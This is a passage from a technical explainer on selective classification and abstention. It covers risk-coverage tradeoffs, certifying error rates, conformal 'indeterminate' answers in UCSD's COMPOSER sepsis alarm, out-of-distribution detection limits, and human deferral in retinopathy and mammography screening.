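Modern researchers split the system into a predictor that chooses an answer and a selection function that decides whether to give it. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, call the combination a selective classifier. As the selection function becomes stricter, the risk-coverage curve plots selective risk (the error rate on the inputs the system answers) against coverage (the share of inputs it answers). The curve runs from a system that answers everything to one that never makes an error.

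El-Yaniv and Wiener asked how many cases a system can answer without ever being wrong. They assumed that the data contain no noise and that the true rule is among those the system considers. The best strategy is then to keep every rule that fits the training examples and answer only where they all agree. Suppose a system must learn the length at which a post office calls a parcel large. It has seen a 30 cm parcel called small and a 50 cm parcel called large. Any cut-off between 30 and 50 cm fits, so the system can safely call parcels under 30 cm small and those over 50 cm large, but it has to decline in between.

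If the number of candidate rules is finite, the share of cases declined shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. This result does not extend to linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary across several measurements. El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed a distribution of cases on which any linear classifier that guarantees no errors must decline every case. A buyer who insists on no errors may therefore get a system that never answers, and noise in real data makes this more likely.

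### From a target error rate to a threshold

Chow's rule requires someone to set numerical penalties for errors and rejections. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, doubt that this is practical in many applications, such as setting the penalty for a car's autopilot handing control back to the driver. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes two alternatives. The user can cap selective risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize selective risk.

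A cap on risk is easier to state than the penalty for an error, but it applies to an average, so it can allow answers that would be better withheld. In the earlier courier example, the software broke 70 of 700 promises at a threshold of 0.8 and 16 of 400 at a threshold of 0.9. A company with a 10% cap could use the lower threshold. But 54 of the 300 extra promises would be broken, an error rate of 18%. If the penalty is 10 for a broken promise and 1 for declining, making those 300 promises adds 540 in penalties and declining them adds only 300, so Chow's rule would reject them.

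The user chooses a target error rate and a small probability δ of exceeding it. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure then finds a threshold for answering that keeps the error rate on answered cases at or below the target with probability at least 1 − δ.

1. Take a trained classifier and a set of labelled cases that it did not see in training.
2. Sort the cases by the classifier's confidence score.
3. Use the score of the middle case as a trial threshold, and count the errors among the cases at or above it.
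4. Find the highest error rate still compatible with that count. This is the rate at which so few errors would occur with a probability of only δ divided by the number of steps in the search.
5. If that rate is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more cases. If not, raise it.
6. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time, and report the last threshold with the error bound that goes with it.

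With 25,000 labelled cases, the search takes 15 steps. The confidence score does not have to be a true probability, because the procedure uses it only to rank the cases. If the ranking is poor, the final bound can be far from the target.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that was then the standard test of image recognition. They used about 25,000 images to choose each threshold and a similar number to check it, with δ set at 0.001. In their best-known result, which allows five guesses per image, a network called ResNet-50 could answer 59% of images with a guaranteed error rate of 2%. The next table gives ResNet-50's results when only the first guess counted.

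| Target error rate | Error rate on new images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 26% |
| 5% | 4.7% | 49% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 65% |
| 20% | 19.6% | 87% |
| 25% | 24.5% | 96% |

Across three image datasets and 38 combinations of network, task and target, the error rate on new images never exceeded the bound. These networks are long out of date, but the tradeoff between errors and coverage (the share of images the classifier answers) is still instructive. Cutting the error rate from 25% to 10% reduced coverage by about a third, and cutting it from 10% to 2% reduced the remaining coverage by well over half.

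The choice of confidence score also mattered. The simplest score, the network's largest output, gave a 10% error rate at 60% coverage. A more elaborate score, which measured how much the output varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off, gave an error rate of more than 20%.

### Why a 1% error rate takes 299 cases to certify

Every threshold in that table depends on labelled test cases, which can also be thin evidence. *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments*, published by Bell Labs in 1962, examines how accurate the error and rejection rates measured on a test sample are, and how that accuracy improves as the sample grows.

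Suppose a company wants 95% confidence that its system errs on fewer than 1% of the cases it accepts. It tests n accepted cases and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be 0.99 multiplied by itself n times. The company needs that chance to be 5% or less:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

So the company needs 299 accepted cases without an error. This is the calculation in step 4 of the procedure, with an error count of zero and a single threshold. One error raises the requirement to 473 cases, and two raise it to 628. Mowbray needed more than 250 accidents before he would trust an accident rate, but the company doesn't need to observe any errors, because it only has to show that its error rate is below a limit, not measure the rate.

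Good systems often fail this test. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without an error. Even a system with an error rate of 0.1% fails about one time in four. A company with a good system should therefore plan for a larger test that allows a few errors.

The 299 cases must also be cases the system accepts. If it accepts only 26% of inputs, as ResNet-50 does at the strictest target, the company has to collect about 1,150 cases to get 299 accepted.

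The problem is much worse for rare groups. Suppose one accepted case in fifty comes from a particular group, such as documents in an unusual script. A test of 299 accepted cases will include about six of them. Even if all six answers are correct, the test rules out only error rates above 39% for that group, at 95% confidence. The overall certificate would still be valid for the average case, but it would provide almost no information about the group. Certifying the group separately takes 299 of its own accepted cases, or about 15,000 accepted cases in all if the company samples at random. Seeking out the group deliberately takes far less work. A single threshold can also produce very different coverage in different groups, which matters a great deal in lending.

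Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% requires 2,995 error-free test cases, and showing that it is below 0.01% requires 29,956. The more serious an error would be, the lower the limit a company will want, so the most dangerous applications need the most test data.

A company that tries several thresholds on the same data and picks whichever passes can no longer claim 95% confidence. A system with a true error rate of exactly 1% passes the 299-case test about 5% of the time by luck. If a company tested fifteen such systems on separate data, the chance that at least one passed would be about 54%. The chance is usually lower for fifteen thresholds tried on the same cases, because their results overlap.

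Geifman and El-Yaniv deal with this by dividing δ among the steps of the search. With fifteen steps and 95% confidence overall, each step can have only a one in 300 chance of being wrong, and the number of error-free cases needed rises from 299 to 568. A company can also choose its threshold on one set of data and certify only that threshold on a fresh set, which again takes 299 error-free cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv did not correct for the several targets they reported in each table. They argued that δ was too small for this to matter, which seems fair for six or seven targets at 0.001 each but would not be at 0.05.

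### How far real classifiers fall short

A perfect selection function would reject every error before it rejected a single correct answer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology measured how close real systems came. Its report, *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters* (Geist and Wilkinson, 1992), compared more than two dozen systems that had each read 58,646 handwritten digits and given each digit a confidence score. When a typical system rejected the 2% of digits it was least confident about, only about half of them were errors. Further rejections helped less and less, because the share of errors among newly rejected digits fell in step with the errors that remained.

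The most accurate system had the least useful confidence scores. It misread 1.6% of digits when it had to classify every digit, but it would have misread only about 4% of the digits it rejected first, so rejecting them hardly improved its accuracy. A buyer who planned to have clerks read the rejected digits might have done better with a less accurate system.

Another entrant deliberately gave an impossible answer for 90% of the digits it rejected, which guaranteed that they counted as errors. This made its rejections look unusually efficient and its forced accuracy look worse, with no benefit to its readers. Anyone who scores a system on its rejections should also check the error rate at the coverage they intend to use.

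Geist also read 10,000 of the digits himself. He rejected 1.2% and misread 0.35% of the rest, less than a quarter of the best machine's error rate at the same rejection rate. This result is more than thirty years old and comes from one person reading part of the test. A person with Geist's error rate would mislabel about one digit in 299, so a flawless machine could easily fail the certification test because of a bad label.

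Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, break down the distance between a real classifier and a perfect one. If a classifier is right on 80% of all cases, a perfect selection function would let it answer that 80% without an error. At 90% coverage it would have to include some errors, and its accuracy would be 0.8/0.9, or 89%. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the shortfall to five sources:

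- Some cases are truly ambiguous, so even the best possible model would get some of them wrong.
- The model may be too simple to learn the right rule.
- The confidence score may put cases in the wrong order, so that the system accepts some errors before some correct answers.
- A small test sample makes both the threshold and the measured accuracy uncertain.
- Training may have stopped short of the best solution, or the new data may differ from the old.

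The first item means that the perfect curve is often unattainable. Geist and Wilkinson had made the same point about handwriting, where some digits look like a 4 to one reader and a 9 to another. An ideal reader would give the more likely answer with an accurate probability, and some of the answers it withheld would have been correct.

The third item explains why recalibration, a common remedy, often helps little. Recalibration adjusts confidence scores to match how often the system is right. If it turns every 0.99 into 0.9 and every 0.9 into 0.7, the scores may reflect the system's accuracy better, but the order of the cases stays the same. A system that answers the 80% of cases with the highest scores would therefore answer the same cases as before and make the same errors. In tests with three networks on a set of small photographs, Rabanser and Papernot found that the most widely used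 method greatly improved calibration but left the shortfall almost unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall most, because it changes the order of the cases.

Recalibration is still worthwhile for a company that uses Chow's rule, because a threshold of 0.9 makes sense only if the classifier is right nine times in ten when it reports 0.9 confidence. It does little for a company that decides in advance what share of inputs the classifier will answer. Averaging the networks' outputs does not help when all the networks lack the same data, as in Young's puzzle.

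Rabanser and Papernot also describe a check on the order of the cases. A developer can train a second model to predict when the first will be wrong. If the second model finds errors better than the first model's confidence scores do, those scores are missing information that could improve the order.

All of this assumes that the developer wants honest scores. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, shows that somebody can manipulate a model's uncertainty to hide errors or deny people service while its accuracy stays high. A lender could train a model to report low confidence for applicants it would rather not serve, then cite caution as the reason for rejecting them. Rabanser's defence combines a calibration audit with cryptographic proof that the audited model is the one in use. The audit can detect artificially low confidence because the model is right far more often on those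 cases than its confidence implies.

### When new cases differ from the test cases

Chow's rule assumes calibrated probabilities and known penalties for errors and for declining to answer. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure needs neither, although whoever chooses the target error rate must still judge how bad errors are. The procedure must also assume that new cases come from the same population as the test cases. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of risk certificates for image classifiers, states this assumption explicitly and makes no claim about cases from a different population.

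A small change in the inputs can invalidate a certificate. Suppose a system has a 1% error rate on the cases it accepts. A new kind of document then arrives and makes up one in twenty accepted cases, and the system misreads 40% of these. The error rate on all accepted cases rises to about 3%, while the certificate still gives a limit of 1%.

A selective classifier may fail to reject the unfamiliar cases it gets wrong. Rabanser and Papernot tested selective classifiers on photographs with increasing amounts of artificial corruption, and on a cancer-detection dataset whose test images came from a different hospital system. As the changes grew more severe, the classifiers fell further below the ideal curve. They were confidently wrong on many of the altered images, so abstaining no longer separated easy cases from hard ones. They failed in the same way on the satellite images under simulated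 cloud.

One response is to test again whenever conditions change. *SHIFT-JEV* divides a system's working life into a series of regimes, with a batch of labelled cases available after each one, and aims to keep selective risk below the target throughout. Certification therefore has to be repeated. A company with a 1% limit, whose data change every month, would need at least 299 newly labelled, error-free cases a month, and would get them only after the system had already been operating under the new conditions. To catch an unfamiliar case when it arrives, the system needs a separate check on whether the input resembles its training data. Some hospital alarms now include such a check.

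## A hospital sepsis alarm that can answer "indeterminate"

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and accounts for roughly one hospital death in three. Early treatment helps, so many hospitals run software that watches patients' records and warns staff when sepsis looks likely. These programs often raise false alarms, partly because patients and record-keeping vary between hospitals and many readings are missing.

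COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego (UCSD), checks whether a patient's data resemble its training data before it gives a risk score. If they do not, it returns "indeterminate". *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. Every hour, the model takes in 40 variables, made up of vital signs, laboratory results and personal details, and gives older measurements less weight. A neural network condenses these into a short list of numbers. A test called conformal prediction then determines whether a second network may use the list to calculate the patient's risk of sepsis.

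### Ranking a new patient against 99 old ones

Conformal prediction turns any strangeness score into a test with a known rate of false rejections. Suppose a hospital has a formula that scores how unusual a patient's readings are, and has stored the readings of 99 past patients. When a new patient arrives, the test works as follows.

1. Score the 99 stored patients and the new one with the same formula.
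2. Count the stored patients who are at least as strange as the new one.
3. Add 1 to the count, for the new patient, and divide by 100. The result is the p-value.
4. Answer "indeterminate" if the p-value is 0.05 or less. Otherwise, make a prediction.

If 40 stored patients are at least as strange as the new one, the p-value is 41/100, or 0.41, and the model makes a prediction. If only two are, the p-value is 0.03 and the model returns "indeterminate".

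The guarantee depends on the 100 patients being exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Random draws from one population meet this condition. The new patient is then equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks in strangeness, and so has a 5% chance of being among the five strangest. The test therefore wrongly rejects 5% of familiar patients, however their readings are distributed.

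The number of stored cases limits how strict the test can be. With 18 stored patients, the smallest possible p-value is 1/19, or about 0.053, so a test at 0.05 would never reject anyone. The 5% false-rejection rate is an average over all the sets of 99 patients the hospital might have stored. For one particular set, the long-run rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 10%. Storing 999 patients would narrow that range to about 4% to 6%.

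The guarantee doesn't ensure that the test detects unfamiliar patients. If the strangeness score were a random number, the test would reject 5% of familiar patients, as guaranteed, but also only 5% of unfamiliar ones. A patient with a new disease and ordinary readings would pass under most scores. Passing also doesn't mean that the prediction is right, because a model can be wrong about a typical patient. And the 5% applies to patients overall, so a small group, such as transplant patients, could be rejected far more often.

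A low p-value is also not the probability that the patient is familiar. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients are unfamiliar and the test flags 80 of them. If it also flags 5% of the 9,900 familiar patients, or 495, only about 14% of the "indeterminate" answers concern unfamiliar patients.

### How COMPOSER applies the test

COMPOSER compares each patient with two stored sets of cases, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. It makes a prediction if the p-value for either set is above 0.05. A case looks strange if its list of numbers points in a different direction from the lists in the set. The p-value formula divides by the number of stored cases without counting the new one, which makes almost no difference. With 99 stored cases and a threshold of 0.05, COMPOSER would reject exactly the same patients either way.

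In a bigger departure from the textbook method, Shashikumar and colleagues chose the stored cases selectively instead of at random. They searched for the limits on missing data and prediction error that gave the best results, counting missed sepsis more heavily than false alarms, and stored only cases within those limits. "Indeterminate" therefore means that a patient is unlike the cases on which the model did well. That is arguably more useful than knowing only that a patient is unfamiliar, but the 5% guarantee no longer holds.

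The study used records of 515,720 patients in intensive care units and emergency departments at UCSD and Emory University. The researchers trained the model on UCSD patients and tested it on other UCSD patients, later UCSD patients, and Emory patients. The next table shows the share of hourly readings that COMPOSER marked indeterminate in each test group.

| Unit | Hours without sepsis | Hours counted as septic |
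|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6% to 27.8% | 12.4% to 13.9% |
| Emergency department | 13.6% to 16.1% | 6.5% to 9.9% |

Every figure is above 5%, even though one test group in each kind of unit was a random sample of the same UCSD population that supplied the training data. If the stored cases were chosen at random, a familiar patient would rarely fail against both sets. The hospital therefore has to measure the rejection rate, which could change if the model were used elsewhere.

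COMPOSER rejected septic hours about half as often as other hours. In the median test group, it rejected every hour for only 1.1% of septic patients.

In Emory's intensive care units, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, against 0.296 for a plain neural network with the same inputs. In a full 20-bed unit, that is a little under one false alarm an hour instead of about six. In Emory's emergency departments, COMPOSER raised 0.038 per patient-hour and the neural network raised 0.172. In UCSD's intensive care units, COMPOSER raised 0.029, against 0.132 for a commercial alert from Epic, which makes hospital record software.

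It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the "indeterminate" answer, because the plain network also lacked COMPOSER's treatment of old measurements and other parts of its design. COMPOSER rejected about a quarter of the non-septic hours in intensive care. If those hours were as prone to false alarms as the others, rejecting them would have removed about a quarter of the false alarms, but the actual reduction at Emory was 85%. Either the rejected hours were unusually prone to false alarms, or other parts of the model accounted for much of the reduction.

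The paper's figures for the share of correct alarms are also puzzling. It gives 24.3% for COMPOSER in Emory's intensive care units and 23.0% for the plain network. But only 3% of the hours there counted as septic, so if a network raised 0.296 false alarms per patient-hour, at most about 9% of its alarms could be correct. The paper must have counted alarms differently for the two measures.

Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious how staff should treat indeterminate patients differently from low-risk ones. They suggest sorting indeterminate cases by risk score and by how much data is missing, and ordering more laboratory tests for some of them. Without such a rule, a nurse may be reassured when no alarm sounds.

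### Five months in two emergency departments

UCSD switched COMPOSER on in its two emergency departments in December 2022. If the risk score passed a threshold, a warning appeared when a nurse opened the patient's chart. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared 5,065 septic patients from the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it.

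The system produced about 235 alerts a month, fewer than two per nurse. In over half of cases, the nurse chose the response "Will Notify MD Immediately".

| Outcome | Before | Expected after, without COMPOSER | Actual after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Received the full set of recommended sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Antibiotics on time | 82.8% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
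| Recommended fluids on time | 54.2% | 53.9% | 59.3% |

The middle column comes from a statistical model that forecast each outcome from earlier trends, the season, patient numbers, and patients' age and illness. The death rate was 1.9 percentage points below the forecast (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), or about 22 fewer deaths over the five months. The number of patients who went to intensive care did not change significantly.

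Most of the estimated benefit, 1.1 percentage points, comes from the forecast that the death rate would otherwise have risen. The death rate fell by only 0.8 points, and with these numbers of patients, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 40% of the time. A rise is plausible because the months after the launch were mostly winter and spring, and sepsis patients tend to do worse in winter. But the estimate depends on how well the model adjusted for such differences. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

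The alert may also have changed who counted as septic. The study's definition required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, and an alert can prompt doctors to order both. The departments recorded about 7.2 septic patients a day before the launch and 7.9 after it. If the extra patients were milder cases, the death rate would fall even without better treatment. Patients before and after the launch had similar organ damage and blood results at the onset of sepsis, which counts against this explanation but does not rule it out.

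A before-and-after study cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes made at the same time. UCSD also trained its nurses, sent them regular feedback, and adjusted the algorithm after doctors reviewed its output in a silent trial. Boussina and colleagues report no other quality campaign in that period, but they had no comparison department without the alert. They also didn't measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as needless antibiotics.

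The study provides even less evidence about the effect of the "indeterminate" answer, because both departments used the complete system. To isolate that effect, a hospital would have to compare COMPOSER with a version that always gives a risk score, ideally by assigning patients or departments at random. Fewer false alarms could well make nurses take the remaining alarms more seriously, but these data cannot show whether that happened.

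A later UCSD system handles patients who are familiar but ambiguous, whereas the conformal test is meant to catch unfamiliar ones. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes how patients with middling COMPOSER scores, a range where few alarms prove right, go to a language model that evaluates 19 possible diagnoses, including conditions that mimic sepsis.

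### Three kinds of strangeness score

A conformal test can use any strangeness score, and the score determines how many unfamiliar cases the test catches. Researchers usually grade a score by its AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar case gets a higher strangeness score than a random familiar one. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's confidence measures how sure it is about which of its known labels fits best. That would make low confidence an unreliable sign that an input is unfamiliar, though treating it as one is the simplest approach. A model trained only to tell cars from trucks may confidently call a dog a truck if the dog shares some feature that separates trucks from cars. A familiar photograph that contains two labelled objects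 gets low confidence because both labels fit. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, confidence-based scores also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

Another approach measures how much several models disagree. It works only when the models make different predictions where data are missing, which the networks in Young's puzzle did not. More data can make this approach less reliable. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on images of airplanes, dogs and trucks. The classifier tracked the range of settings consistent with its data, which serves the same purpose as comparing several models. As they added training images, the range narrowed and the classifier became worse at spotting unfamiliar objects, because the new images carried information only about the three familiar classes.

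COMPOSER uses a version of the third approach, which measures how far an input lies from the training data. This distance is usually measured between features that a network has learned, and training does not push a network to learn features its task does not need. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so it gave them similar features, and distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

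Distance from the training data can fail as a test of unfamiliarity even when it is computed on the raw measurements. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, trained models on data about white wines and tested whether they could recognise red wines as unfamiliar. Distance alone achieved an AUROC of 0.98, but this fell to 0.54 when the researchers kept only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. A classifier trained on both colours still reached 0.95, which shows that the remaining red wines had unusual combinations of properties. Disagreement between networks was the best of the methods trained only on white wine, but it reached just 0.67.

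Training a model on some unfamiliar examples can teach it an "anything else" category, but it may still mishandle inputs that don't resemble those examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It handled bottles and cans well, since they resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A hospital could use this method for faults it can foresee, such as a disconnected sensor, but it can't collect examples of a disease that nobody has seen.

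### When detection can be learned at all

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no method can detect every kind of unfamiliar input. They call detection learnable if some method, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the best available rule for every permitted kind of unfamiliar case. If nothing restricts the unfamiliar cases, detection is not learnable for any set of rules that offers a real choice between accepting and rejecting.

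The trouble arises when some patients with a new disease have the same readings as some flu patients. The model should accept patients with those readings as familiar if the new disease will account for 1% of them, but reject them if it will account for 90%. The training data contain only familiar patients and look identical in both cases, so no amount of training data can show which rule is better.

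Fang and colleagues showed that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar cases never share the same readings. Without such overlap, standard fully connected networks can learn it only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They also found favourable conditions, such as images that differ clearly from the familiar ones in both subject and style, but concluded that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. In a longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they proved similar limits for detectors judged by how well they rank cases, a measure that doesn't require choosing a threshold.

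Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, give a more hopeful result for when every unfamiliar case lies at least some known distance from every possible familiar one. The model can then accept anything within that distance of a stored case and reject the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar case, and it will reject fewer familiar ones as it stores more. Without such a gap, unfamiliar cases can fall between stored ones, and Garov and Chaudhuri proved that detection can then be impossible even with no limit on the number of examples or the complexity of the rule.

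A hospital can't check this condition in advance because it doesn't know how far future unfamiliar patients will be from its current ones. But the result explains why distance works well on very different inputs and badly on similar ones.

### Can a model separate ignorance from chance?

A hospital would also like to know whether a model's uncertainty is epistemic, which calls for more records of the right kind, or aleatoric, which may call for a new test on the patient. Many methods produce a separate number for each, but researchers disagree about whether the two numbers measure different things.

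*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared a wide range of methods on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and found none that separated the two in practice. The two numbers often rise and fall together. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites rank correlations between them of at least 0.88 on a smaller image collection. A correlation of 1 would mean that both numbers put the images in the same order.

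A high correlation between the two estimates doesn't prove failure, though, because some inputs may be both rare and ambiguous. The better test is to change only one kind of uncertainty and check whether the estimate of the other stays the same. *Not Just How Much, But Where* reports that one pretrained model's epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.985 with the true aleatoric uncertainty, so it was almost entirely measuring the wrong kind. For a model trained from scratch, the correlation was only 0.312.

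Some researchers think the problem comes from computing both numbers from the same output. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one part of a model to predict the model's avoidable errors and a separate part to predict where human labellers disagree. This greatly reduced the correlation on five benchmarks without making the predictions worse.

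Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods on data for which they could calculate the true epistemic and aleatoric uncertainties. They kept the measurements from 13 real datasets but generated the outcomes with their own random processes. The methods' epistemic estimates had rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.69 with the true values, and their aleatoric estimates did better, at 0.42 to 0.86. Under a common definition of epistemic uncertainty, the two true uncertainties had a correlation of 0.42 with each other. For most methods, the two estimates had a correlation of 0.33 to 0.57, so much of the methods' apparent confusion between the two uncertainties reflected a real correlation in the data. Under a broader definition that includes the model's bias, the estimates were more correlated with each other than the true values were.

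So partial separation seems possible, at least on numerical data whose true uncertainty the researchers control. But a good epistemic estimate may still fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. The two methods that tracked the true uncertainty best scored only 0.55 and 0.53 on the red wines matched for distance, lower than ensembles that tracked it less well.

### Detectors on recent benchmarks

Large tests show the same gap between easy and hard cases. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares about a dozen methods on a standard set of image tests. With the threshold set to classify 95% of one kind of image correctly, whether familiar or unfamiliar, the new method misclassified 70% of the other kind on the hardest test, which was the best result listed. On a collection of nature photographs, it misclassified 15%.

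Detection does not always improve as a classifier becomes more accurate. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detection methods on 56 image models with the same architecture but different training. Detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the standard model's level, then declined slightly as newer training recipes raised accuracy further. No method was best for every model. A hospital that retrains its model to make better predictions therefore has to test its detector again.

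The tests can also mislead. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traces one detector's AUROC of 0.326, much worse than guessing, to a test in which the supposedly unfamiliar class of documents had been in the training data. When the researchers left that class out of training, the AUROC rose to 0.911. They checked 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets and found no sign that the usual way of building such tests introduces this mistake.

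For hospitals, the most relevant benchmark is an older one that uses intensive care records. In *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023), one method distinguished between patients from two databases with an AUROC of at least 0.965, whichever database it was trained on. But when it was trained only on patients over 70, its AUROC for detecting younger patients was 0.50 in one database and 0.57 in the other. If a hospital used a sepsis model trained on elderly patients in a ward of younger adults, this kind of check could therefore fail to flag the difference.

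That would matter only if the model made worse predictions for younger patients, and a strangeness score can't show whether it does. Li and colleagues make a similar point about scans from a different hospital: a model that still works on them is more useful than one that flags them all as different. UCSD therefore also checks COMPOSER against what happens to patients. Every two weeks, it measures how many sepsis cases the model catches and how many of its alarms are correct, and it has a plan to retrain the model if either figure falls too low. A dashboard tracks the median of every input. These checks can reveal a change in the patient population, but they will not identify a single unfamiliar patient in time to help.

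## Eye and breast screening: passing doubtful cases to people

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels caused by diabetes, can lead to blindness if nobody catches it early. Thailand aims to screen 60% of its roughly 4.5 million people with diabetes every year, but it has only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses in local clinics photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. Google built a system that could grade a photograph in under ten minutes, and Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) describe nurses' experience with it at 11 Thai clinics in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. They found that before the system arrived, nurses emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks, and the specialist typically replied one to two weeks later.

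The system did not grade photographs below a set quality. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that a blur or dark area can hide the parts of the eye needed for a definite result. The developers had also trained the system on high-quality scans, so a dim photograph was close to falling outside its training data. Rejecting such photographs was a reasonable precaution, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

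A patient with a rejected image had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid time off. Nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing the photograph, and they resented sending people away when they could see no sign of disease. Slow internet connections delayed results, though they did not cause the system to reject images, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

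At national scale, refusals like these would overwhelm the specialists. If Thailand met its target, it would screen 2.7 million people a year. Rejecting a fifth of them would create 540,000 referrals for poor images alone, or 2,700 per specialist.

The developer set the image quality threshold, but when the system refused an image, patients paid for the journey and nurses dealt with the complaints. A developer who reports accuracy only on accepted images has a strong incentive to set the threshold high, because refusals improve the reported figure and do the developer no harm.

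In response, Beede's team had eye specialists review each rejected image alongside the patient's medical records before anyone referred the patient. The quality threshold could stay where it was, because a rejected image now took a few minutes of a specialist's time instead of a day of the patient's.

### CoDoC: comparing the AI with the clinician

CoDoC, a system from Google and its research lab DeepMind, takes account of whether a clinician would do better than the AI with the same evidence, which the quality threshold in Thailand did not. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes a design that works with an existing diagnostic AI that nobody is allowed to modify, a common restriction in medicine for regulatory and commercial reasons. For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's confidence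 score, the clinician's opinion, and whether the patient had the disease. It then finds the ranges of scores in which clinicians did better than the AI, and defers new cases in those ranges to a clinician.

Suppose a clinic has 10,000 past mammograms, 100 of them from women with cancer. The AI would recall every woman in a band of scores just above its cut-off for more tests. This band contains 10 women with cancer and 300 without. The clinicians cleared 200 of the healthy women but missed one cancer. Deferring the band to the clinicians would clear an extra 2% of all the healthy women (200 of 9,900) and miss an extra 1% of the cancers (1 of 100). The clinic should defer if it gives the two percentages equal weight, but let the AI decide if it gives missed cancers three times the weight.

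A band with so few cancers is thin evidence, since one more missed cancer would have made the two percentages about equal. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates by also counting cases with similar scores. Dvijotham and colleagues found that smoothing made almost no difference on large datasets compared with a plain search for the best thresholds, but it helped on a US dataset with few cancers.

Researchers tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In the UK, two people read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements.

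| Who decides | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The AI alone did worse than the two readers on both measures, but the combination could beat the readers because they and the AI made different mistakes. With CoDoC set to reduce false alarms, recalls fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, and the average number of human readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The table's figures imply about a fifth fewer false alarms, although the paper's headline figure is 25%.

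The other setting is less impressive than it looks, because it raised false alarms from 3.9% to 4.9% of healthy women, an increase of about a quarter. Dvijotham and colleagues describe its rate of clearing healthy women as no worse than the readers', but they allowed a margin of five percentage points.

On a US dataset, paired with a different AI, CoDoC found 96.7% of cancers, the same as the radiologists, and cleared 90.9% of healthy women, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists. It also halved the number of human readings. But the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so 96.7% means 29 out of 30, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as 83%.

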